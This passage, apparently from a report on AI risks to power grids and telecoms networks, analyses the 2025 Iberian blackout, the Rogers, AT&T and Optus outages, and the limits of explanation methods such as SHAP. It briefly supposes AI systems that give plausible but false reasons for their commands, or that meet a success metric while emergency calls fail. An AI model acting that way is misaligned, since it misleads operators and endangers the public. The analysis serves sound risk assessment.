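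### Opening the wrong breaker

Errors in switching and protection leave the least time to react. Stewart and colleagues warn that if utilities use AI in protective relays or to isolate faults, wrong decisions could lead to cascading outages.

Suppose three identical power lines run side by side. Each carries 600 megawatts and can safely carry 1,000. Lightning disables one, and the other two then carry 900 megawatts each, which is within their limits, as the N-1 rule requires. An AI system then misreads the disturbance and disconnects a second line. The third now has to carry all 1,800 megawatts, so its protection disconnects it. The power shifts to other lines, which may not have enough spare capacity either.

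The operator in this example followed the N-1 rule, but that rule doesn't cover a failure followed by a wrong response to it. Protection systems act mainly after something has gone wrong, so their mistakes tend to come when the grid has the least spare capacity. If a utility has 500 faults a year and its AI responds wrongly to one in a thousand, the AI will make a mistake about once every two years.

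The AI could also fail to disconnect a faulty line. Relays further away would then have to isolate the fault, usually cutting off a larger area. Making a system more sensitive reduces these missed faults but increases false trips, so the operator needs to know both rates from the supplier.

Opacity can slow restoration. A modern conventional relay records which measurement went past which setting, and staff can use the record to judge whether the line is safe to switch back on. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), warns that black-box outputs are hard to verify before an operator makes system-wide changes based on them. Reversing a change is hard for the same reason. If staff don't know why the AI disconnected a line, they can either send a crew to inspect many kilometres of it or restore the power without knowing whether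 a wire is on the ground.

### Many devices responding to the same signal

An AI system can disturb a grid if it controls enough small devices at once. Stewart and colleagues mention synchronised responses that destabilise frequency or voltage.

Suppose 200,000 homes have batteries that can each charge at 5 kilowatts, and all of them use the same supplier's software. When the price of electricity drops, the software starts charging every battery, which adds 1 gigawatt of demand. The grid could easily manage this increase over ten minutes, but if it happens within a second, the effect on frequency is much the same as losing a large power station. On a 60-hertz grid with 200 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, frequency would start to fall at 0.15 hertz per second.

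Devices meant to stabilise the grid can also overcorrect. If the grid is half a gigawatt short and every battery responds by supplying full power, one gigawatt in total, the shortage becomes a surplus of half a gigawatt. The batteries may then all switch off, and the shortage returns.

The N-1 rule is a poor defence against this because it treats each battery as a separate component, too small to matter. In practice, the batteries' shared software acts as a single component that can fail in every home at once. A test on one battery would find nothing wrong. The grid operator may not know that the batteries share a model, and even if it does, it probably can't switch the model off without the supplier's help.

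### Thirty-two seconds in Spain and Portugal

The 2025 blackout shows how quickly many separate responses can add up. Each generator disconnected to protect itself, and each disconnection made conditions worse for those still connected. AI didn't cause the blackout, but badly coordinated AI might behave the same way.

The problem was high voltage. Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of alternating current's power that moves back and forth between equipment without delivering any energy. Lightly loaded transmission lines produce reactive power and push voltage up, while generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb it and bring voltage down.

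ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from the association of Europe's transmission operators, describes how voltage control failed. Earlier that day, the Spanish and French operators had damped oscillations in power flows with measures agreed in advance. These measures left some lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Many renewable generators absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so they absorbed less when they produced less. Some conventional power stations did not follow the rules on how much to absorb.

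Staff also had to connect shunt reactors by hand. They had disconnected some when voltage was low during the oscillations, and at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. Staff had no time to connect the rest. Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, compared with 420 in Portugal. This higher limit left little room before generators started to disconnect themselves.

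| Time on 28 April 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of wind and solar generation disconnected in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts of solar generation disconnected in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts of wind and solar generation disconnected in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency fell, and Spain and Portugal lost synchronism with the rest of continental Europe |
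| 12:33:21 | All the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected |
| 12:33:29 | Spain and Portugal were in full blackout |

The last of these times comes from Digital Substation and the others from ENTSO-E. The whole sequence took 32 seconds, 13 of them after the loss in Badajoz. Nobody in a control room could have worked out what was happening and responded in that time.

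The automatic defences worked, disconnecting customers to stop frequency falling, but ENTSO-E found that this load shedding couldn't stop a collapse caused by excessive voltage. Disconnecting customers can even raise voltage further, because it leaves the lines more lightly loaded. An AI controller that had learned to protect frequency could easily make the same mistake and disconnect customers when voltage was already too high. If the controller were opaque, staff might not discover this flaw until the controller had made the mistake.

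The blackout is also an argument for more automation, since automatic equipment could have connected the reactors faster than people did, but that equipment wouldn't need to be AI. The panel mostly recommends better voltage control, protection settings and coordination, and says the technology for its solutions already exists.

### Finding the cause and restoring the power

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* shows how long it can take to explain a failure of this size. Two weeks after the blackout, the association set up a 49-member panel, which published a factual report in October 2025 and its final report on 20 March 2026, nearly 11 months after the event. ENTSO-E attributes the blackout to many interacting factors rather than a single root cause.

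Nearly all of this concerned equipment that engineers understand. Even so, the panel had to estimate how much generation the smallest units had lost, and part of its evidence about household solar panels came from one inverter company. If those inverters had used an opaque AI model, investigators would also have needed the exact version of the model and the readings it received that day. Without these, investigators could have established that the inverters disconnected but not why, and Spain would have had to reconnect them without knowing whether the same thing would happen again.

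Restoring power took much longer than losing it. After a full blackout, operators have to start a few power stations without power from the grid, build small islands of supply around them and then join the islands together. Power Peak Digest, another trade publication, reports that some of the first attempts failed. Portugal's transmission system was fully restored at 00:22 the next day and Spain's at 04:00, about 12 and 15½ hours after the collapse.

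AI could complicate a restart. A model trained on an intact grid has probably seen few small, unstable islands, so its advice is least reliable during a restart. Stewart and colleagues warn that some AI-based controls may also lack a robust manual override. If staff think an AI system helped cause the blackout, they will need to disable it and anything that depends on it before restarting the grid, which will take far longer if nobody has kept an inventory of these systems.

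### What happened to phones and people

During the 2025 blackout, mobile networks ran on batteries and generators at first, then failed as these ran out. *How Spain's Mobile Networks Performed During the Iberian Grid Collapse* (Kehoe, 2025) uses signal data from phones to estimate the share of users with no service at all. The share was below 0.5% before the blackout. It reached about 12% on the worst-affected Spanish network after two hours, and more than half of all users across large parts of Spain between 21:00 and 22:00.

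Backup power made a big difference in Portugal. According to Kehoe's *From Vulnerability to Resilience* (2025), the share of customers without service peaked at just over 16% on MEO's network, which had large, widespread battery reserves. On DIGI's newer network it reached about 90%, and customers were cut off for more than a day. The Portuguese regulator found that landline customers had trouble reaching the emergency number, 112, but that calls still got through where at least one mobile network was working (Lusa, *Portugal*, 2025).

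Officials counted eight deaths, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Four of them involved dangers such as fires and carbon monoxide poisoning, which can happen when people improvise light, heat or electricity at home. The full toll was probably higher. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates that Spain had 167 more deaths than expected on the day of the blackout and the two days after it, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. The expected number was based on earlier years and adjusted for factors such as temperature and public holidays. Women aged 85 and over accounted for most of the increase. The study found no clear increase in Portugal.

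The Spanish estimate is uncertain. Over the whole week the increase was no longer clear, possibly because some of those who died were very frail and would have died within days anyway. An earlier paper, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), estimated 147 extra deaths over three days, with a range from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more. The weather was mild during the blackout, and one of the same length in a heatwave or a cold spell would probably kill more people.

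### Why a clean record would prove little

AI caused neither of these blackouts, but they are very weak evidence of how often AI has contributed to smaller disturbances. Official incident records aren't good evidence of that either.

An official body can attribute a disturbance to an AI system only if it investigates the disturbance, learns that the system was involved and obtains enough records to work out what the system did. Any of these steps can fail. Europe's expert panels have a legal mandate to investigate major incidents, so they might never investigate an AI error that cut off one town. A utility could accurately report "a forecast error" or "an incorrect relay operation" without mentioning that the forecast or the relay used AI. The utility might not know that AI was involved if the supplier never disclosed it.

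Grid operators also haven't used AI much for work where an error would be most dangerous. CSIS cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 70% of grid operators said they used AI for managing equipment and planning, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as forecasting demand. AI systems that act on the grid by themselves are rarer still, so they have had little opportunity to cause a blackout.

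Even if a supplier's product has never caused a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be significant. If a group of similar systems has run for a total of n years without a failure, the true rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ n per year, at the usual 95% level of confidence. For example, a hundred systems that have each run for three years have 300 years of operation between them, so even with no failures, the rate could be 1% per system per year, or an average of one serious failure a year across the hundred systems. This calculation assumes that future conditions will resemble past ones and that the systems fail independently, which they won't if they share a model.

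Near misses are more informative than blackouts because there are more of them. An operator can record each time staff rejected a dangerous recommendation, a separate check blocked an action or a forecast error used up most of the reserve. If an AI system proposed disconnecting the wrong line ten times in a year and staff caught it every time, the system would have caused no blackouts, but the operator would still have good reason not to let it act alone.

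## How an AI error could take down a telecoms network

Telecoms operators install spare routers, cables and radio sites so that customers keep their service when one of them breaks. Spares help much less against a wrong instruction, because the operator often sends the same instruction to the spares. An AI error that reached something the whole network relies on could therefore cut off millions of people without breaking any equipment.

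Rogers in Canada, AT&T in the United States and Optus in Australia have each had a serious outage after a faulty change to its network. People and conventional software caused all three, but AI is starting to do some of the same work.

### Where AI can act

Many of a mobile network's fastest adjustments happen in the radio access network, the antennas, radios and computers at or near the masts. Operators traditionally bought most of this equipment for an area from one supplier, whose own software controlled it. Open radio access networks use published interfaces so products from different suppliers can work together. They also add a controller that runs applications, much as a phone does, and operators can buy those applications from other companies.

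The controller has two parts. The faster one takes between 10 milliseconds and a second to make adjustments, such as moving phones from a crowded cell (the area covered by one set of radio equipment) to an emptier one. The slower one takes a second or more and sets broader policies, such as how many cells to keep on overnight. Staff could approve those policies before they take effect, but nobody can approve a change that happens in 10 milliseconds. An AI application in the faster part is therefore an acting system, even if its vendor describes it differently.

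Whether or not their networks are open, operators use self-healing software as well as software that switches cells off in quiet hours to save energy. Self-healing software restarts a failed cell, or raises the power of neighbouring cells or tilts their antennas to cover the gap. It can only respond to failures it detects, and some cells show as healthy while carrying no calls.

Deeper in the network, AI can choose routes for traffic, compare routers' settings with an approved version or score how risky a planned change is. Language-model agents can also turn an engineer's request in ordinary English into commands and, if they have the authority, send those commands to the equipment. The commands can be valid and still do the wrong thing. If an engineer asks an agent to remove filters that no longer serve a purpose, the agent has to work out which ones those are, which is difficult because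 the only person who remembers why a filter exists may have retired.

TM Forum's six levels describe how much of this work software does:

| Level | How the network runs |
|---|---|
| 0: manual | People do the work, using software to see what is happening |
| 1: assisted | Software carries out repetitive tasks that people have set up |
| 2: partial autonomy | Software handles some tasks from start to finish under fixed rules |
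| 3: conditional autonomy | Software notices changing conditions and adapts to them in some parts of the network |
| 4: high autonomy | Software predicts problems and makes decisions across several parts of the network |
| 5: full autonomy | Software runs the whole network in all conditions |

As of 2026, most operators still place themselves between Levels 1 and 3. A low level doesn't protect an operator from a large outage, because the scale measures who does the work, not how far a mistake can spread.

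### Conflicting commands and false measurements

Applications that an operator buys from different suppliers may work against each other. Suppose two cells of equal capacity cover the same suburb, with cell A 15% full and cell B 70% full. An energy-saving application switches off any cell that is less than 20% full, so it switches off A. A's phones move to B, which is now 85% full. A second supplier's application is designed to keep every cell below 80%, so it switches A back on and moves some phones there, leaving B 75% full and A 10% full. A is still below 20%, so the first application switches it off again.

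If this happens once a minute at 5,000 sites, with 100 phones moving each way each time, the network has to process a million extra transfers a minute. Both applications are doing what their suppliers promised, and testing either one alone would reveal no fault.

An engineer could spot this conflict fairly easily, because each rule fits in a sentence. If both applications were neural networks, the engineer would see cells going on and off for no obvious reason. Applications can also conflict without changing the same setting. One might tilt an antenna downwards to reduce interference, and another might raise the power to fill the resulting gap in coverage, which would bring the interference back. The operator can configure the controller to give one application priority, but only after someone has noticed the conflict.

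False measurements are a separate danger. Applications rely on readings from phones and radio equipment, such as signal strength and the number of connected devices, and several may take them from the same database. If a faulty or malicious application alters that database, the others will act on false data. For example, if a stadium cell that is 90% full appeared to be 10% full, the energy-saving application would switch it off in the middle of a match. An attacker could cause this without controlling the energy-saving application or understanding its model.

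Most errors like these would probably stay local, since thousands of other cells would keep working. An error can take down a whole network only if it reaches something all the cells share.

### Rogers, July 2022

Rogers's mobile and landline networks shared one core. Rogers's distribution routers, which sit between customers' connections and the core, held routes to destinations across the internet. A filter limited how many of those routes they passed to the core routers. At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July 2022, staff deleted the filter while tidying up configuration files. The core began to fail within two minutes, and within 15 minutes every core router had received more routes than its memory could hold.

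More than 12 million customers lost service, and Rogers took until 7:00 the next morning to restore it, according to *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review by the consultancy Xona Partners for Canada's telecoms regulator.

The simplest missing safeguard was a limit on how many routes a core router would accept. With that limit, deleting the filter would not have crashed the core. Rogers also hadn't tested the change in a laboratory, because its risk rating didn't require a test. The deletion was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Rogers had rated the first phase as high-risk, but its risk-assessment algorithm lowered the rating after earlier successes, and by the sixth phase it was low. The low rating also meant that staff didn't need approval from more senior levels.

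Five straight successes are weak evidence of safety. A type of change that fails 45% of the time still has about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding five times in a row. The sixth phase was also a different type of change, since it removed a filter that the earlier phases had left in place.

Rogers then took about 14 hours to find the cause. Its engineers normally reached the routers through a management network that ran over the same core, so they lost access to the equipment they needed to examine. The network operations centre had no backup connection from another company. Many staff had only Rogers phones, and the company took about five hours to start sending rival operators' SIM cards to its remote sites. Staff had also made several changes that night. They mainly suspected two of them and reversed the wrong one first. They also concentrated on the core routers that had crashed rather than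 the distribution routers that were flooding them.

Many customers couldn't reach 911. The masts were still transmitting, so most phones stayed connected to Rogers and didn't try another operator's network. If the masts had gone off completely, more phones might have switched. An energy-saving AI that leaves a cell transmitting but unable to connect calls may therefore be more dangerous than one that turns the cell off.

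The published review doesn't attribute any deaths to the outage or name AI as a cause, though the risk-assessment algorithm made a decision close to the kind an AI system might make. A spreadsheet formula could have given the same credit for past successes. Rogers has since adopted an algorithm that considers more factors and would have rated the change as high-risk. Xona Partners call the new algorithm complex and say it can only be judged in use, which would be just as true of a machine-learning model.

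### AT&T, February 2024

At 2:42 on the morning of 22 February 2024, AT&T made a network change that contained a configuration error, and an outage began three minutes later, according to Fierce Network's *FCC says this is what caused AT&T's big outage in February*. The FCC (Federal Communications Commission) is the US telecoms regulator.

An employee had put the misconfigured equipment into service without a proper peer review. Urgent Communications' *FCC study pins all blame on AT&T for massive mobile outage* explains that the network then entered "protect mode", an automatic response that disconnected everything to stop the problem from spreading. This cut the radio towers off from the systems that handled voice calls and 5G data.

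AT&T's automatic protection therefore turned one employee's mistake into a nationwide outage, though the mistake might have done other damage without that protection. Anyone planning a safe state for an AI system to fall back on should check how that state affects customers, because disconnecting a network may protect its equipment but also stops people from calling an ambulance.

The outage lasted at least 12 hours and affected more than 125 million devices. It blocked more than 92 million voice calls and more than 25,000 attempts to reach 911, according to the Benton Institute's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024), a summary of the FCC's report. The same person may have made several of these calls, and the figures don't measure how many callers were harmed.

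The FCC also criticised AT&T's testing. The company had either used a test environment that didn't match the live network or failed to test how the error would affect the rest of the network. It also didn't test the equipment after installing it. Tech.co's *The Real Reason Behind the AT&T Outage That Blocked 92M Calls* reports that the FCC thought such a test might have helped AT&T find and start fixing the fault sooner.

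The FCC's explanation involves an employee, a weak review process and conventional automation, not AI. The regulator later sent operators a list of good practices, saying that recent outages show how much careful preparation any change to a working network needs (FCC). That advice covers software updates and configuration changes in general, so an operator could reasonably apply it to AI-written changes.

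### Optus, September 2025

The Optus outage blocked far fewer calls, but nearly all of them were to Australia's emergency number, Triple Zero (000). Ordinary calls failed briefly and then connected by another route.

Optus had asked Nokia, its contractor, to upgrade 18 firewalls, which control what traffic may pass. The first 15 upgrades went well. For the sixteenth, an Optus engineer decided to isolate the equipment first, "to err on the side of caution". None of the six earlier upgrades to this type of firewall had involved isolation. Isolating the equipment was safe only if someone also diverted the traffic, and nobody did.

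Nokia chose a 2022 procedure that didn't automatically include the diversion, even though it had a newer one. Three reviewers missed the problem. Nokia also classed the work as having no impact on customers, which let it skip a deeper engineering review. The trade newsletter CommsDay wrote a detailed account of these errors, published by the Australian telecoms society TelSoc, based on an independent review that Optus commissioned from Kerry Schott.

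| Time on 18 September 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Shortly after midnight | Nokia isolated the equipment, and many emergency calls began to fail |
| Minutes later | Nokia received an alert and dismissed it as a side effect of the work |
| About half an hour after that | A second alert arrived. Optus asked whether the firewall work had caused it, but nobody investigated |
| From 10:13 | Five customers reported, over about four hours, that they couldn't reach 000. Call-centre staff didn't pass on their reports |
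| 13:31 | South Australia's ambulance service notified Optus |
| 13:51 | Optus declared a major incident |
| 14:20 | Optus told Nokia to reverse the change, and service returned within minutes |

During those roughly 14 hours, people made 605 attempts to call 000 through the affected part of the network, and only 150 connected. Optus's monitoring combined emergency calls from the whole country, which hid the failures in a few states. Staff checked the network after the work but didn't notice that more calls were failing.

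Another safety measure probably made the outage worse. A phone that can't get an emergency call through on one network is supposed to try another, and a timer controls how long it keeps trying. Optus had cut its timer from 600 seconds to 10 to fix a problem that stopped some Google phones from reconnecting to 000 after a failed call. The shorter timer appears to have made phones less likely to reach a rival's network during the outage, when only 66 calls got through that way. An AI system that adjusted such timers to improve everyday results could easily make emergency calls less reliable in an outage without anyone noticing.

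Sources differ on how many people died. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* says early reports linked the outage to four deaths, while Chisholm, in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, gave the government's figure as three. The number is hard to establish partly because a failed call doesn't prove that an ambulance would otherwise have arrived in time.

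Australia's telecoms regulator took Optus to court in July 2026, alleging 1,005 breaches of its emergency-call obligations (ACMA, 2026). The maximum penalty is A$250,000 for each breach, or about A$251 million in total, but the court has not yet ruled and may impose much less.

The review does not include AI in its explanation. Schott blamed at least ten mistakes by people at Optus and Nokia, and wrote that only carelessness and a failure to follow procedure could explain them. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), by a software engineer who studies outages, disputes that explanation. It points out that the engineer who isolated the firewall correctly followed a procedure that colleagues had chosen and reviewed. It also criticises the review for barely examining why those decisions made sense at the time.

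The criticism seems fair, and it matters for AI because an operator that blames careless people may replace them with software. If the real causes were an outdated procedure and monitoring that hid local failures, the software would have had the same procedure and monitoring.

### What an opaque system would change

AI would probably differ from human engineers mainly in how many changes it makes. People usually make risky changes late at night, in a planned period, and keep a record of each one. AI software that adjusts 5,000 sites four times an hour makes 20,000 changes an hour, even at the busiest times of day. A bad change made by AI wouldn't necessarily spread faster, since Rogers and AT&T each lost a national network within minutes of a change made by a person.

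This makes a fault harder to find. Rogers's engineers first investigated the wrong change even though they had only two main possible causes to consider. Engineers can sometimes skip the search by restoring yesterday's settings, but those settings may no longer be safe if AI has moved traffic and switched equipment on and off all day.

When an opaque AI makes a change, investigators also lose the quickest way to find out why, which is to ask whoever made it. Schott's review found that an engineer had isolated the firewall out of caution. If a neural network had made the same decision, it would have left a record of its inputs and output but not of why it chose that output, and a language model might have written a plausible reason that had little to do with how it produced the command. People don't always leave a good explanation either. The review couldn't establish why Nokia had chosen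 the 2022 procedure.

A language-model agent could well have chosen the same procedure. If it searched Nokia's documents for instructions on isolating a firewall, the old version might have matched the request best. Adding three AI reviewers might not help if all three used the same model, because they would tend to overlook the same missing step.

An AI that filters alarms could cause a similar problem by hiding an important one. After the Rogers outage, Xona Partners recommended software that suppresses unnecessary alarms during planned work, so that staff can concentrate on the important ones. At Optus, the important alarm looked like a side effect of planned work. An AI filter trained on engineers' past decisions could have learned to hide it, because engineers would have dismissed many such alarms before, usually correctly.

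An AI system can also meet its target while emergency calls fail. If a network carries 10 million calls in a day, 455 failed emergency calls lower its overall success rate by less than 0.005 percentage points. Optus's chief executive said that the company's data had shown nothing abnormal after the firewall upgrade and that the company didn't specifically monitor emergency calls, according to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*. Reversing the upgrade would have barely improved the score of AI software trained to keep the overall success rate high. A simple alarm that counted failed emergency calls in each state would have been much more useful, and it wouldn't need AI.

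Software can be opaque in this way without any AI. In July 2026, Telstra, another Australian operator, had an outage that disrupted payments, trains and some emergency calls. Maintenance had caused a device that keeps the network's time to reset its date to 2006. The network's digital certificates, which equipment uses to prove its identity, then stopped working. techpartner.news' *Telstra CEO points to undocumented software change for outage in Senate testimony* attributes the reset to a deliberate design change that nobody had documented. Without that documentation, the engineers doing the maintenance could hardly have planned for the reset.

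Telstra's outage also shows the limits of testing straight after a change. *Triple Zero Senate Inquiry, opening statement from Vicki Brady* reports that Telstra's test calls to 000 went through. The fault reached more of the network as people woke up and started using their phones. Tests run early in the morning could likewise miss an AI error that appears only when traffic rises.

None of these accounts lists AI as a cause. As with blackouts, though, a report could truthfully give the cause as "configuration error" even if a language model had written the configuration.

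### When every device reconnects at once

A network can fail again while it is recovering. Phones that have lost service keep trying to register, and each attempt sends messages to the core. Engineers call a surge of these messages a signalling storm. Suppose 10 million phones try to reconnect and the core can register 20,000 a second. Registering them all takes more than eight minutes, even if every attempt succeeds. If attempts time out after 30 seconds and the phones try again, most attempts will fail and add to the load.

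Rogers avoided a signalling storm in 2022 by letting phones back onto the network gradually, which it had learned to do from an outage in April 2021. Xona Partners describe these storms as one of the most common causes of mobile outages. A controller that restores everything as fast as possible could trigger a storm and turn a short interruption into a long one.

The load can also come from devices other than phones. iTnews' *Telstra explains why Triple Zero transfers failed* describes an earlier fault that began when many medical alert devices tried to register at 3:30 am. The network could have coped with them alone, but other activity pushed a database to its maximum number of connections. This triggered a hidden software fault, and the system that identified callers' numbers couldn't recover.

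AI could cause a similar surge by restarting many cells at once. Suppose a self-healing model has learned that restarting a cell usually fixes a certain error. The error then appears at 3,000 sites because a link they share has failed. Restarting all the cells won't repair the link, but it will disconnect every phone that was still connected and make them all register again. The model's training data may include thousands of examples of a single broken cell but none of 3,000 cells affected by the same distant fault.

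Opacity would make this harder to stop. Staff would see a flood of registrations and might blame the phones or an attack, as Rogers did when its technology chief warned competitors about possible cyberattacks. If staff didn't know the model was restarting cells, they might clear the surge, but it could return.

### How power grids and telecoms networks depend on each other

Radio sites need electricity, and grid operators need communications to restore it, so a long failure in either network can prolong a failure in the other.

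A site's battery life is the battery's usable stored energy divided by the power the site draws. A battery with 10 kilowatt-hours can run a 2.5-kilowatt site for four hours. If energy-saving software halves the site's power use by keeping only basic coverage on, the battery lasts eight hours. That helps, but it would still not have covered the 15½ hours Spain needed to restore its transmission grid in 2025.

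The same software could also drain the site's backup battery faster during a blackout. People make more calls in a blackout, so a model that switches capacity on when traffic rises will draw more power while the site is running on its battery. To avoid this, the software would need a signal that the site is on battery power, and it would have to be set to put hours of basic service ahead of fast downloads. Anyone who approves energy-saving AI should ask what it does when the mains power fails, since its ordinary training data may contain few examples of this.

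Grid operators need communications most when restarting the grid, because staff have to agree each step with power stations and send crews to substations. Some grid operators have private communications networks with long-lasting batteries, but others lease connections from telecoms companies. Energy companies and utilities were among the customers that lost service in the Rogers outage.

If a grid operator loses remote control of 40 substations and has ten crews, each crew has to visit four. If each visit takes an hour, including the drive, the restart takes about four hours longer, and more radio sites run out of battery during that time. The crews then become harder to reach by phone, which slows the work further.

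A telecoms failure alone usually wouldn't black out a grid, because relays and many generator controls act on local measurements. Staff would still lose monitoring data from parts of the grid and might not be able to respond properly if something else failed.

AI can create dependencies between a power grid and a telecoms network that neither operator has noticed. A grid operator might use a model to choose which neighbourhoods to disconnect in an emergency, with the goal of affecting as few customers as possible. A building that houses a mobile network's core may count as a single customer, so the model could cut its power first. The building's generators should start, but if they fail, millions of people could lose phone service, including the crews trying to restore the power.

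Xona Partners recommend that critical services such as utilities arrange a backup connection from a second telecoms company with independent infrastructure. The operator of such a service should check that the two companies don't share a cable or a data centre, and ask whether both manage their networks with AI from the same supplier. If they do, one faulty update could disable both connections.

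## What explanations of an AI system can and cannot show

Staff deciding whether to follow an AI system's advice and people investigating its failures both want to know why it produced a particular output. An operator can use a model simple enough for an engineer to follow, or an opaque model with a second program that explains its outputs afterwards. CISA advises operators to explore both approaches where possible, but leaves open whether the methods for explaining opaque models are good enough for operational technology.

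### Models an engineer can read

An interpretable model is one whose steps a person can follow from input to output. Linear models are among the simplest. A linear forecast of electricity demand might start at 900 megawatts, add 7 for each degree above 20°C or subtract 7 for each degree below it, and subtract 20 on public holidays. An engineer can work out without a computer that the forecast for a working day at 30°C is 970 megawatts. The engineer can also see where the model will go wrong. It still adds 7 megawatts per degree at 45°C, when most air conditioners are already running at full power, and it predicts that demand will keep falling as the weather gets colder, although people turn on heaters.

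A small decision tree is easy to follow, but nobody can read one with 5,000 branches. Averaging a readable tree with six other models, as ERCOT does, also makes the final forecast hard to follow.

Physics-based models use equations that engineers already trust, and hybrid models combine those equations with machine learning. For example, the current a power line can safely carry depends on how quickly the line loses heat, which depends partly on the wind. A utility could use a neural network to predict the wind and a standard heat equation to turn that prediction into a current limit. Nobody could follow how the network reached its prediction, but staff could compare the prediction with a wind gauge. They would lose that check if the network calculated the current limit directly from weather data.

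### How feature attribution works

The best-known way to explain an opaque model is feature attribution, which divides an output among the inputs. Suppose a neural network forecasts demand of 1,000 megawatts in a city at 5 pm on a hot public holiday. An attribution program might produce this breakdown:

| Part of the forecast | Megawatts |
|---|---|
| Average forecast | 900 |
| Temperature | +70 |
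| Hour of the day | +50 |
| Public holiday | −20 |
| Forecast | 1,000 |

To get these numbers, the program gives the network only some of the real inputs and fills in the others with typical values. Suppose the network forecasts 950 megawatts with only the real temperature, 930 with only the real hour, and 1,020 with both. Temperature then adds 50 megawatts if the program enters it before the hour, but 90 if it enters it after, because heat raises demand more in the late afternoon. SHAP, a widely used method, averages over every possible order, so it credits temperature with 70 megawatts. The hour adds either 30 or 70, which averages to 50. The holiday subtracts 20 in any order.

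SHAP's split of the megawatts between temperature and hour is partly a convention. Forty of them appear only when it is both hot and late in the afternoon, and SHAP assigns half of those forty to each input.

A model with n inputs has 2ⁿ combinations of inputs to try. With 20 inputs, that is more than a million, so for many models the software tries a sample and estimates the rest. Two runs can then explain the same forecast differently. LIME, another common method, fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour around a single case, and the result depends on which nearby cases it samples. *The Black Box Problem* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, concludes that both methods fall short on stability and on fidelity, meaning how well an explanation matches the model. The preprint is a weak source, but the stability problem follows from the methods' use of sampling.

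### What the sum leaves out

The method makes the breakdown add up to the forecast of 1,000, even if demand turns out to be 1,300.

Attribution doesn't show whether the inputs were right. If a faulty thermometer reads 30°C on a 20°C day, the program still attributes 70 megawatts to temperature. Someone who has just been outside might find this odd, and catching such errors is one of the better uses of attribution. But if the thermometer is stuck at its usual reading during a heatwave, the program attributes almost no megawatts to temperature and the explanation looks normal.

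An explanation of a model's output also doesn't show whether the model works in current conditions. During a storm that has cut off power to a third of the city, a network trained on ordinary days may forecast demand from customers who have no power, and the breakdown of how much each input contributed to the forecast will look much as it does on any other day. Staff need a separate check on whether the day's inputs resemble the training data.

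Inputs that rise and fall together cause a subtler problem. Suppose the city has two weather stations whose readings almost always agree. One network might use only the first station, and another might use both equally. Their forecasts would be nearly identical until a station failed. If the first station failed, the first network's error could be twice the second's, but if the other station failed, the first network would be unaffected. An operator would like the explanation to show which network it has, but some versions of attribution give credit to a station the network ignores, because that station's readings predict the other's. Other versions avoid this by feeding the network impossible combinations, such as 35°C at one station and 5°C at the other, and relying on the resulting forecasts.

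The explanation also depends on which average the program uses. If the 900 megawatts is the average over a whole year, switching to the average for hot afternoons would remove most of the credit given to temperature and hour, even though the network and its forecast stayed the same.

These limits matter less to someone who has time to investigate. *Secondary control activation analysed and predicted with explainable AI* (2021) applies explainable machine learning to the use of reserve power in Germany. An analyst who finds a surprising pattern in such a study can spend a week checking it, while an operator on shift may have only a minute to do so.

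### Whether explanations help grid staff catch errors

Grid staff can already check a proposed action by simulating it. They mostly look for solutions by hand, drawing on experience, and test them in simulation with little automated help, according to *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025).

*Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) presents an AI assistant that ranks possible switching actions in less than a second and lets staff test each one in a simulation of the power flows. The simulation shows what an action would probably do, but not why the AI ranks it highly. Knowing the likely effect is usually more useful. The simulation can still mislead staff if it uses the same wrong data about the grid as the AI.

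The Dutch grid operator TenneT uses a similar tool, GridOptions, in its control room. It predicts overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead and offers several ways to relieve them, with evidence for and against each. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested it with all eight senior staff who use it. Each did 11 small tasks, such as finding an overloaded line, and nobody failed any. The average score was 90 out of 100, while trust in AI tools averaged 69.

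TenneT's test shows that staff can use the tool, but not whether they can tell when it is wrong, because the test included no cases where the AI gave poor advice, as the authors acknowledge. The three people who rated their workload put it as low as the scale allowed, so the test probably didn't recreate the pressure of a difficult day in a control room.

An earlier experiment at PNNL unintentionally included poor advice. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes how one participant worked on seven simulated grid problems, each with and without recommendations from an early neural network. The network too often recommended disconnecting customers, but the participant solved every problem without disconnecting any.

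The operator caught the bad advice because he knew that disconnecting customers is a last resort. The tool displayed a list of actions, and he judged them against his operating procedures. He was generally slower with the tool, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. He solved one scenario in 468 seconds without the tool and took 918 seconds when he repeated it with the tool, but his second solution made smaller changes to the grid. One person's results are weak evidence, but they suggest that knowing the grid may help staff catch errors more than knowing the model does. According to the paper, greater transparency alone probably wouldn't have won his trust.

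Staff seem to like explanations. In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues showed a dashboard to five staff from the Boxberg power station in Germany in September 2023 and interviewed each for about 15 minutes. The dashboard uses a neural network trained to reproduce normal sensor readings, so a large gap between the real readings and the network's output signals an anomaly. The dashboard shows which sensors have the largest gaps, what they would normally read, which alarms went off and when something similar last happened.

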